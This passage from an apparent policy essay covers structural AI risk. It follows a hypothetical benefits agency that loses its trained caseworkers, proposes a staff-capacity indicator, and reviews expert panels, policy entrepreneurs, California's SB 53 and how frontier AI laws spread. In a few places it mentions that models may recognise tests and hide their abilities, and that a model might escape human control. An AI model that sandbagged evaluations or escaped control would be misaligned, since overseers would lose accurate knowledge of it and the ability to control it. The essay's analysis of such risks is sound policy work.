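The researchers do worst on tests of validity. Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and economic theory, and they accept that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well those systems serve people. They don't say how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, or at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. They call this loss potentially "effectively irreversible", although the benefits agency's much smaller loss can probably be reversed. The researchers also have several policy aims but haven't agreed on a first step.

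Researchers on dangerous capabilities, who study whether AI models could help with attacks or escape human control, are much better organised.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Structural AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Preventing mass harm | Keeping human influence over institutions |
| Causal beliefs | Certain skills make a model dangerous if someone misuses it or it acts against instructions | Competition displaces people, with no agreement on how far |
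| Tests of validity | Standard tasks that anyone with access to the model can repeat | Historical comparison, economic models and argument |
| Policy aim | Testing before release, and safeguards above a set threshold | Many possible remedies |
| Posts | Government AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, company safety teams | Very few dedicated to the subject |

In one of their tests, CyberGym, an AI agent tries to reproduce known software flaws in 1,507 tasks. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, and developers restricted access to the models with the strongest skills of this kind. The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. Although these tests are far from perfect, an official worried about cyber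 attacks knows which institute to call and what to ask for.

The benefits coalition can look for its experts outside AI safety. Psychologists who study how people work with machines have worried about lost skills for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the hardest parts and less practice at them. Recent evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI in others. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The examinations weren't assigned at random, so changes in the doctors' patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, the study measured how well people perform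 without the machine, which nobody at the benefits agency has done.

Psychologists, auditors, scholars of public administration and the AI researchers who care about the casework finding could therefore form a community around it. They would not need to agree about humanity's future. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. The factions in the benefits case would need to agree that unused skills decline, that a blind test can detect the decline, and that public agencies should run one.

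### What the two international panels say

Two international groups already summarise the evidence on AI for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced the current edition, which makes no policy recommendations. They discuss effects on labour markets and human autonomy as systemic risks. They find no clear effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. They also report early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its wrong answers.

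The United Nations panel has 40 members from every region of the world, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it together. The panel wrote its first report in three months and published it in July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

The United Nations panel writes mostly about countries' dependence on AI. Most countries rely on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, and may gain access to the technology while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Most governments lack the technical staff to keep up, even in rich countries. The evidence on labour is mixed. Employment has fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel draws no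 firm conclusion about the overall effect and warns that some companies exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs.

The panel's remarks on autonomy are closest to the casework finding. The panel writes that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement, and that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the result. The benefits agency has had this arrangement since year five. The panel also admits that the evidence on autonomy consists of "snapshots" and does not show how effects add up over time. A yearly staff test would start to fill that gap for one kind of institution.

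Neither group can order anyone to do anything. The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI and, much like the IPCC's, is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. But the panel has a regular audience of governments, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It can also publish shorter briefs and says it is ready to take on tasks set by member states. The coalition could ask its government to request a brief on whether public agencies can still work without AI. A sympathetic official in the foreign ministry might be able to make that request without a vote in Parliament.

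In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to go further and agree on a multilateral framework to manage AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The suggested starting point is a set of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026), but Guterres has no power to make states agree to any of this.

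A framework that starts from testing will favour researchers on dangerous capabilities, because they already have tests. But Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Suppose the benefits agency's system failed for a day and nobody could make an urgent payment by hand. That would count as a near miss only if the definition covered the loss of human backup. The coalition's experts should therefore propose such wording while governments are still drafting.

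### What a statistics office could publish now

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of human influence. Three of them show how much work it takes to turn a good idea into an official statistic.

AI's share of economic output is the hardest to calculate. National accounts divide income mainly between workers' pay and business profits, and they don't separate AI's contribution from the rest of the profits. Suppose an insurer pays £2 million for an AI service that replaces £8 million of wages. One statistician could credit AI with the £2 million the supplier earned, and another with the £8 million the same work used to cost. Until statisticians agree on a rule, the best available substitute is labour's share of income, which many statistical offices already publish. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. A fall would be a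 warning, but it could have causes other than AI.

The share of major corporate decisions that AI makes is also hard to measure, because companies do not keep a common record of "major" decisions. In most surveys, a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would also count as a human decision-maker. Decisions by public agencies look easier to measure because the agencies record each case. A statistics office could ask them how many decisions they issued without any person opening the file.

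The complexity of legislation is the easiest measure to publish, because the texts are public and a computer can count words, cross-references and amendments. But laws were becoming longer and harder to follow well before anyone used AI to draft them. A better measure would be whether a sample of adults, given a rule that affects them, can say what it requires.

| Proposed measure | What an office could publish now | What it would still miss |
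|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | Labour's share of income, and surveys of how many businesses use AI | The value that AI itself adds |
| Share of decisions made by AI | Fully automated decisions, for public agencies that keep logs | Decisions that a person approves without thinking |
| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references and yearly amendments | Whether people understand the law, and whether AI made it harder |

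The United Nations panel similarly expects AI's economic effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and AI developers give statisticians more access.

### One indicator for the benefits agency

None of these measures would reveal the casework problem. An agency could automate 95% of its decisions and keep enough experts to review every dispute, while another automated half and kept nobody. The coalition needs to measure what people can still do when the system is off. One suitable indicator is the share of disputed claims that staff could decide soundly without it:

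C = (n × r × q) / D

Here n is the number of qualified staff, r is the number of claims each has time to attempt in a month, q is the share of attempts that end in a sound decision on time, and D is the number of disputed claims that arrive in a month.

In year ten the agency has no qualified staff, so n is zero and C is 0%. Suppose it then rebuilds a team of 30 caseworkers, each with time for 50 claims a month, and receives 2,000 disputed claims a month. An auditor draws 200 old files at random. The team finishes 180 of them on time, and outside assessors judge 162 of those 180 decisions sound.

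- q = 162 / 200 = 81%
- Sound decisions per month = 30 × 50 × 0.81 = 1,215
- C = 1,215 / 2,000 = 61%

With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 86% for q and 57% to 65% for C. The agency could therefore give a competent human decision to most, but not all, of the people who dispute a refusal. If the supplier withdrew and all 40,000 of the agency's monthly claims needed a caseworker, the same team could handle only 3%. The auditor should publish both figures, or managers may present a small review team as a backup for the whole service.

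Small samples are less useful for spotting a trend. If q dropped from 81% to 75% the next year, the auditor probably couldn't distinguish the decline from chance with two samples of 200. The auditor would need about 750 files in each year for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is half a month's work for the team.

The assessors should not see the system's decision or use it as the correct answer, because staff would then score best by imitating the system. The auditor should also choose the files and the staff who take part. Otherwise managers could enter their five best caseworkers and train them for the test.

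### Who chose the experts?

Expert networks attract serious criticism for being narrow, unelected, and funded by interested parties. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) finds that research on these networks has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. This research is therefore a poor guide to how often expert networks fail, because researchers are unlikely to write a case study of a network that never influenced anyone.

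The two AI panels show how expert groups can be too narrow. The UN panel's members come from many regions, but most are computer scientists. The panel also repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio has a leading role in both, so a minister should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations. For the staff test, the coalition should recruit people who know how benefit offices work, including former caseworkers and advisers who help claimants appeal.

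The UN panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but some have held senior research posts at technology companies, such as Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Excluding everyone with industry experience would exclude much of the expertise. Much research on catastrophic AI risk depends on a few philanthropic funders or on AI companies themselves. A funder's interest gives outsiders a reason to want results they can check, though it does not make a result wrong.

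Haas's distinction between experts and interest groups suggests how the experts could show which they are. Before testing how soundly the agency's present employees decide a sample of cases, the experts should publish who pays them and which result would change their minds. For example, they might commit to dropping their finding if the employees decided 80% of the sample soundly. The supplier's statistician could comment on the method before anyone sees a result. If the experts kept campaigning after a result that they had said would change their minds, everyone could see that they were an interest group.

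The complaint that nobody elected the experts is harder to answer, because whoever defines the options has power even if someone else makes the final choice. Leaving the matter to experts would also be an odd response to the public's loss of influence. Experts can establish that C is 61% and estimate what it would cost to reach 90%. They have no special authority to decide which figure is high enough, because that means weighing faster payments and lower taxes against a claimant's chance of a competent review. Parliament should set the minimum after hearing from both claimants and the people who designed the test.

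## Finding the people who will press for a change

Experts can measure what the agency's staff can do, and Parliament can set a minimum, but somebody first has to get the question onto Parliament's agenda. That takes years and may fail, so the coalition needs to know who might attempt it and why.

### Problems, solutions and politics

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the American federal government, mainly about health and transport. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, statistics, accidents and complaints persuade officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often for years before anyone has a use for them, and drop those that look too expensive or impractical. The politics stream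 consists of elections, changes of minister, lobbying and shifts in public mood.

A policy window is a short period when the three streams can come together. Some windows open on a known date, such as a contract renewal, and others follow a scandal. They close when attention moves on or the people in office change. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs join the streams while a window is open. In the benefits case, an entrepreneur would have to bring together the figures on trained staff, a draft of the staff test and a minister who wants something to announce.

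Kingdon's three streams are not always separate. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) applies his framework to six Gulf monarchies, where national plans from the top drive all three streams. In the benefits agency example, the finance ministry has a milder form of the same power, because it influences which solutions officials estimate costs for and which ones ministers hear about. A policy entrepreneur would therefore need a base outside the ministry's control.

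### What entrepreneurs do and what they need

Policy entrepreneurs do much of their work before a window opens. They define the problem so that others see their own interest in it, build a team, wear down objections in repeated meetings, and keep a draft ready. In *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, Mintrom describes how a team in Minnesota promoted school choice, which lets parents choose a school other than their local one. Some members had ideas and local connections, and others were experienced legislators who knew parliamentary procedure in detail.

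Pressing for a change requires persistence, access to the people who decide, and credibility with them. Credibility can come from expertise, a position or past achievements, and it depends on the audience. A retired caseworker might have credibility with a committee but none with the finance ministry.

Mintrom illustrates such qualities with John F. Kennedy, Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King, but a list of traits drawn from people who succeeded can't show how many equally tenacious people failed.

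### Do entrepreneurs make a difference?

*Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (Mintrom, 1997) tested the idea on school choice in the 48 contiguous American states from 1987 to 1992. Mintrom sent a postal survey about advocates of school choice to members of each state's education policy elite, and used their answers to identify entrepreneurs in 26 states. He then used event history analysis, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a state acts in a given year if it hasn't already. After accounting for rival explanations, he found that the presence and actions of entrepreneurs significantly raised both the chance that legislatures considered school choice and the chance that they approved it.

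"Significantly" means the result was unlikely to be due to chance, not that the effect was large. But even a modest yearly effect can add up. If an entrepreneur raised a state's chance of acting from 5% to 10% a year, the chance that it acted within six years would rise from 26% to 47%.

The survey may also have missed entrepreneurs who failed. Wikisum's *Mintrom*, a set of anonymous student notes on the study, points out that people remember winners better than losers. Suppose, for example, that 24 of 48 states have an entrepreneur, the entrepreneurs have no effect, and six states in each half adopt the policy. Respondents remember all six entrepreneurs in states that adopted it but only nine of the 18 in states that didn't. The researcher would then count 15 states with an entrepreneur, of which 40% adopted the policy, and 33 without one, of which 18% did. Entrepreneurs would seem to double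 the chance of adoption even though they had no effect.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a sensible advocate starts where the government already seems receptive.

A better method is to look for people who tried. In 2014 Gwen Arnold surveyed municipal clerks across New York State, outside New York City, about hydraulic fracturing. The survey asked each clerk to name the most active person who had pressed the municipality to oppose fracturing and the most active who had pressed it to support fracturing. About 31% replied, naming an opponent in 71 places and a supporter in 37. *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (Arnold 2021) found that entrepreneurs made municipalities more likely to adopt bans or restrictions. Clerks take the minutes at public meetings, so they probably noticed some of the people who failed. But they were recalling events from 2008 to 2012, and a clerk could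 easily forget someone who spoke at two meetings and gave up.

*Finding, distinguishing, and understanding overlooked policy entrepreneurs* proposes another method and applies it to oil and gas drilling in Pennsylvania. The researchers searched local news coverage for possible entrepreneurs and then surveyed the people they found. Newspapers record attempts before anyone knows the outcome, but they favour people who are good at attracting press coverage.

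### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law on the most capable AI models is a useful case because its main sponsor had already failed publicly with an earlier bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in early 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and assess its risks subject to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee their development.

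Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size. He argued that smaller models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was involved in "critical decision-making" or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

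After the veto, the governor convened a group of experts. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June, describing their approach as "trust but verify". Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* lists the report's main recommendations as evidence-based policymaking, transparency, reports of harmful events, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes.

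Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In April 2025, it covered only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no timely opposition to it, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. By 8 July, three weeks after the experts reported, the bill also required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Two business groups now opposed it and the state Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments, but the Senate had already passed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

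| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must put safeguards in place | Developers must publish how they assess and reduce risks |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New state board | Yes | No |
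| Serious incidents | Reports to the attorney general | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, starting with a plan |

The veto message does not explain this pattern very well. Newsom mainly objected to choosing models by size, yet SB 53 still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports for the earlier bill. SB 53 dropped the provisions that set a standard for companies or let the state stop them, and what it kept mostly requires companies to disclose information. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests that the industry's preferences shaped the bill.

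The expert report also gave Newsom a reason to sign that didn't look like backing down. Just before the signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the bill "enacts recommendations" of experts the governor had convened. In the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening them. The experts' influence is hard to separate from the companies', because the experts favoured transparency, which companies also found easier to accept. Expert support was apparently not enough to keep an expensive duty in the bill. In July the Assembly committee cited the experts' support for outside assessment when it proposed annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

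Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a multi-year campaign by Senator Wiener and three organisations. As a sponsor, the group has reason to claim some credit, but the committee records from April and July list the same three sponsors. Wiener also had a bill that was already moving, and he was willing to give up the provisions that had attracted the most resistance.

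Alex Bores sponsored a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that the two measures mirrored each other and that New York's was awaiting the governor's signature. The governor signed an amended version that December. The Act made Bores nationally known but gave him wealthy opponents, who spent heavily against him in the primary he lost.

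### Why they chose catastrophe

Politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. This lack of credit should discourage politicians from preventing AI catastrophes as much as slow dependence on AI.

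The difference is that Wiener and Bores could claim credit for passing a law, whether or not it ever prevented anything. Wiener's office could call SB 53's transparency rules the first in the nation. The harm the bill was meant to prevent was also easy to understand and define. The July version covered risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That definition, like the one in the federal preemption draft, leaves out the benefits agency's gradual loss of caseworkers. Wiener also had organisations ready to sponsor a bill on frontier models, but there are no comparable groups for the casework finding.

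A determined opponent may have helped too. *A threat-centered theory of policy entrepreneurship* (Arnold, 2021) used the New York survey to test whether people become entrepreneurs when they fear losing a policy they care about. If a municipality already had an advocate for fracking, an opponent was about 19 percentage points more likely to emerge in 2009, 33 points in 2010 and 13 points in 2011, though the 2011 result could more easily be due to chance. Local money, politics and land-use powers generally predicted little. Fracking divided New Yorkers bitterly, so the effect may be weaker on calmer subjects such as the benefits agency. Its managers defend their savings, but nobody campaigns for the agency to be unable to decide claims, so there is no such campaign to provoke an opponent.

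Wiener and Bores may have acted on catastrophic risk because they thought it more urgent, and not only for credit. Slow problems also attract policy entrepreneurs. Wiener spent years on California's housing shortage, which grew over decades. But voters feel that shortage each time they pay the rent, whereas claimants feel the agency's loss only when they dispute a refusal.

The annual staff test could make the casework finding more attractive to a politician, because it measures a slow loss every year. A legislator could announce that the agency used to be unable to decide any of its disputed claims without the system and could now decide 61% of them. The improvement would be visible before the next election, even if the supplier never collapsed.

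### A checklist for choosing a candidate

The coalition should look for people who have already tried to change something similar, including those who failed. It could find their names in committee transcripts, audit reports, union newsletters and local papers from the past five years. The table answers six questions about each of four possible candidates. The answers are assumptions about the hypothetical agency, and interviews could prove any of them wrong.

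| Question | Committee chair | State auditor | Union researcher | Agency's chief information officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earlier attempt should we look for? | Questions about suppliers that failed | Reports on dependence on contractors | A campaign to keep trained staff | A budget request for a manual backup |
| Whom can this person reach? | Ministers and managers, in public hearings | The agency, with a right to its records | Staff, and some legislators | Senior managers and the supplier |
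| Who will believe them? | Members of several parties, if the chair is fair | Nearly everyone | Staff and claimants, but few managers | Managers, on technical matters |
| How long can they persist? | Until the next election or reshuffle | Usually for a long fixed term | While the union pays for the work | Until the next job |
| What could they gain within a year? | A hearing and a figure for the newspapers | A report that others use | Skilled posts for members | Money for backup staff |
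| What could they lose? | Favour with party leaders | A reputation for neutrality | Support, if the union settles | The job, after approving the system |

The chair of the public accounts committee is the best candidate to lead, because the subject is already within the committee's remit and a hearing gives the chair a quick public result. The auditor is more credible, but would soon lose the role of broker by arguing for one remedy. It would be enough for the auditor to publish the staff figures and stay out of the campaign.

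The union researcher would be a very good second member of the team, though a poor spokesperson. The team needs someone to find retired caseworkers, draft questions for the chair and rewrite the proposal after each meeting, and the researcher may know the agency better than its managers do.

The chief information officer is harder to predict. Anyone who approved the system has a reason to defend it, but officials sometimes become entrepreneurs under pressure. *Why do Public Servants Become Policy Entrepreneurs?* (Policy & Politics, 2024) describes Swedish-led research on flood risk in which a public servant began to act like one because her superiors left her no choice. A critical audit could have a similar effect. Teodoro (2009), who surveyed American police chiefs and water utility managers, argues that governments' hiring and promotion policies also affect which agency heads become entrepreneurs.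 An officer who hopes to move to a larger agency might want to be known for running the first successful staff test, while one close to retirement might prefer to avoid the disruption.

Before relying on the chair, the coalition should ask the chair to do something small, such as submit one written question about how many employees can decide a claim without the system. A chair who asks again after an evasive answer is more useful than one who gives an enthusiastic speech. The coalition should also brief a second committee member from another party, since the chair may lose the post before the supplier's contract is up for renewal.

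## Predicting which measures spread between jurisdictions

Even if the committee chair wins a staff test for the national benefits agency, many other public offices will keep losing the people who can do their work. A structural risk builds up across many organisations, so a remedy adopted by only one of them does little to reduce it. Research on policy diffusion can help the coalition choose a measure that other governments are likely to copy.

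### The yearly chance of adoption

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, studied how quickly and in what order states adopted 88 programmes, and checked whether states with similar records were in the same region. Early studies like this found that early adopters tended to be larger, richer and more cosmopolitan. These studies were less useful for explaining why neighbouring states acted at about the same time. One state may have copied the other, or both may have had the same problem.

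Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tried to separate these explanations. They followed 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first lottery in the study, to 1986. For each year they estimated the hazard rate, the chance that a state without a lottery would adopt one. States adopted a lottery in only about 3% of the 857 state-years analysed.

States were more likely to adopt a lottery if it was an election year, if incomes were high and if fewer residents belonged to fundamentalist churches. After accounting for these conditions, states were also more likely to adopt one if more of their neighbours had lotteries. In an election year, a state with poor finances had a predicted 2.1% chance of adopting a lottery if no neighbour had one, 6.3% if two did and 15.2% if four did. In the year after an election, a state with average finances had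 a predicted chance of only 0.1% if no neighbour had a lottery and 2.2% if four did.

Berry and Berry concluded that neighbours have more influence on a state that already has reasons to act. This is plausible, but their method made the result almost inevitable. The curve they fitted makes any influence add more percentage points to a state's chance of acting when that chance is already higher, and they included no separate term to test whether neighbours' influence itself changed with the state's own reasons to act.

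A simple version of the model uses odds, the chance of adoption divided by the chance of no adoption:

h / (1 − h) = [h₀ / (1 − h₀)] × mᴺ

Here h₀ is a state's yearly chance of adopting the policy when no neighbour has, N is the number of neighbours that have adopted it, and m is the factor by which each of those neighbours multiplies the odds of adoption. Conditions inside the state, such as its finances and elections, determine h₀. Suppose a province would have a 5% yearly chance of adopting a staff test if no neighbour had one, two of its neighbours have adopted one, and m is 1.5.

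- Odds without the neighbours = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526
- Odds with the neighbours = 0.0526 × 1.5² = 0.118
- Yearly chance with the neighbours = 0.118 / 1.118 = 10.6%
- Chance within five years = 1 − (1 − 0.106)⁵ = 43%
- The same without the neighbours = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

The value of 1.5 is only an illustration, but it is lower than the factor of about 1.8 that the lottery predictions imply for each of the first two neighbours. If the province's chance had started at 2% a year, the same two neighbours would have raised it to 4.4% a year, or 20% over five years. The two neighbours roughly double the yearly chance in both cases, but a province with little interest in the test will probably still do nothing.

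### Why governments copy one another

A neighbour's lottery puts pressure on a state partly because residents can cross the border to buy tickets. Other policies spread for other reasons, and Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, looked for four of them in the smoking rules of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The rules covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to tobacco.

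A city learns when it adopts a rule because the rule worked elsewhere. It competes when it worries about losing customers to places with different rules. It imitates when it wants to resemble a leading city, whatever the rule achieves. It is coerced when another government, usually a higher one, uses laws, money or threats to change what it does. The percentages below, calculated from Shipan and Volden's estimates, show the effect of each mechanism after accounting for the others.

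| Mechanism | Situation | Change in a city's odds of adopting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Cities with the rule cover another 10 percentage points of the state's population | +38% |
| Competition | Three nearby cities of equal size lack the rule | −9% |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the rule | +58% |
| Coercion | The state has a similar law | −29% |
| Coercion | The state forbids local rules | −94% |

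When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, a larger neighbour's rule appeared to triple a city's chance of acting, but much of that effect was learning. A two-year delay roughly halved the estimated effect of imitation, while the effects of learning and competition lasted longer. Larger cities learned more from others and were less influenced by competition.

The data do not fully support these labels. Shipan and Volden measured cities' opportunities to learn, but nobody observed officials reading a study of another city's results. A state smoking law might also reduce local action because cities no longer need their own rule. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on learning, competition and imitation (which he calls emulation), but does not list coercion with them. Coercion still matters to anyone promoting a state AI law, because federal preemption could stop the law from spreading, much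 as state bans blocked local smoking rules.

### Features that help a policy spread

Some policies are easier to copy than others. Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied 27 criminal justice policies in American states between 1973 and 2002. They applied five features from Everett Rogers's research on how new products and practices spread: whether an innovation improves on what it replaces, fits existing practice, is simple, produces visible results and can be tried on a small scale. They found that features including advantage, compatibility and complexity affected how likely a state was to adopt a policy and how much geography and learning mattered to its spread.

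The table applies Rogers's list to a law that requires AI developers to publish safety information and to a rule that requires public agencies to keep enough trained staff to work without AI. The scores, from 0 (poor) to 3 (good), are judgements.

| Feature | Disclosure law | Trained-staff rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 1: outsiders learn more, but companies may change little | 2: claimants get a competent review, though managers see mainly a cost |
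| Compatibility | 3: large developers already publish similar documents | 1: it reverses years of staff cuts |
| Simplicity | 2: a legislature can copy most of the text | 1: each agency needs its own definition of "enough" and "trained" |
| Observability | 3: anyone can see whether the document is online | 1: the backup proves itself only when the system fails |
| Trialability | 2: the law can start with a few companies | 1: training takes years |
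| Total | 11 | 6 |

Adding up the scores assumes that all five features matter equally, which is unlikely. The large gap is still a warning, because the measure that would do more for claimants is also harder to copy.

State AI laws fit this pattern loosely. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists more than 160, and its January update counted at least 19 new bills on chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a Washington law that requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. California and Oregon already had chatbot laws to protect minors. A rule like Washington's is easy to explain, and a parent can check part of it at home. The three states also form a chain of neighbours, as the lottery model would predict, but they have similar politics, so their shared borders may have had little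 effect on the spread.

### What three frontier AI laws have in common

Laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, have spread between states that don't border each other. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds nearly the same core in all three laws. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can enforce each law in court.

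| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
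| Overrides local AI rules | Yes | Silent | Yes |

New York's bill started out further from California's. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes the version that the legislature passed, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing and banned the release of some dangerous models. The governor then negotiated changes that, according to KPMG, were designed to align the bill with California's law. The two stages have confused even specialists. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists, for New York, the $100 million threshold and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 100 victims instead of 50.

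Similar texts do not prove that one state copied another. By July 2025, before any of the three governors had signed a law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found overlapping transparency rules in bills from California, New York and Michigan. It traced the shift towards transparency partly to the controversy over California's vetoed SB 1047. But New York's late amendments and Illinois's nearly identical definitions are hard to explain without copying.

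New York's governor signed before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois lawmakers voted during its first six months, so neither state can have learned from the law's results. They could learn only that a governor would sign such a law and that large developers could tolerate it. Uniform rules also save companies money, which makes it easier for them to accept similar laws in more states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard built by states, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

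Illinois's audit requirement shows how a state can adopt a stronger provision along with familiar text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts SB 53 with an earlier, stricter proposal that required yearly outside audits and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. California enacted neither provision, New York adopted only the deadline, and Illinois adopted both. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from disclosure to verification. However, the audit mainly checks whether a company follows the Act and its own published framework, so a company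 with a weak framework could still pass.

None of the three laws would help the benefits agency, because they regulate developers and cover only single incidents involving weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The closest American examples are laws on government use of AI, such as New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, which Orrick lists as recently amended and expanded.

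Michigan and Massachusetts could show how far the frontier template will spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and includes bills from both states in it. If the two states adopt the shared text but drop the audit requirement, that would suggest that a provision's spread depends more on whether companies will accept it than on whether an earlier law included it.

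### The cost of limiting AI alone

A large developer can publish a document at little cost, but a state that limits how businesses use AI bears most of the cost while the benefit spreads to people elsewhere. Suppose one state's limit on automated management produces $100 million in benefits, shared equally among 50 states, and drives away business worth $5 million. The state gains $2 million and loses $5 million, so it does better by waiting. If all 50 states adopted the limit, each would gain $100 million at a cost of at most $5 million.

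Even then, any one state could save $5 million by repealing its limit and would lose only $2 million of the benefit. The arrangement becomes stable if the limit's cost to each state falls below $2 million as businesses run out of places to move to. Shipan and Volden's finding about nearby cities matters here because neighbours that act together remove the closest destinations for those businesses, which a state acting alone cannot do.

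A legislature can also avoid much of the problem by applying its law to what companies sell in the state, wherever their offices are. A frontier developer that left California would still have to obey SB 53 if it wanted customers there. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

The benefits agency has no competitors, and most of the people who would gain from a competent review live in the country that would pay for it. American states sometimes keep benefits low for fear of attracting claimants from elsewhere, but a staff test does not raise anyone's payment, so competition is a poor reason to refuse one. The finance ministry will object to the cost instead.

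### Will others follow Europe's delay?

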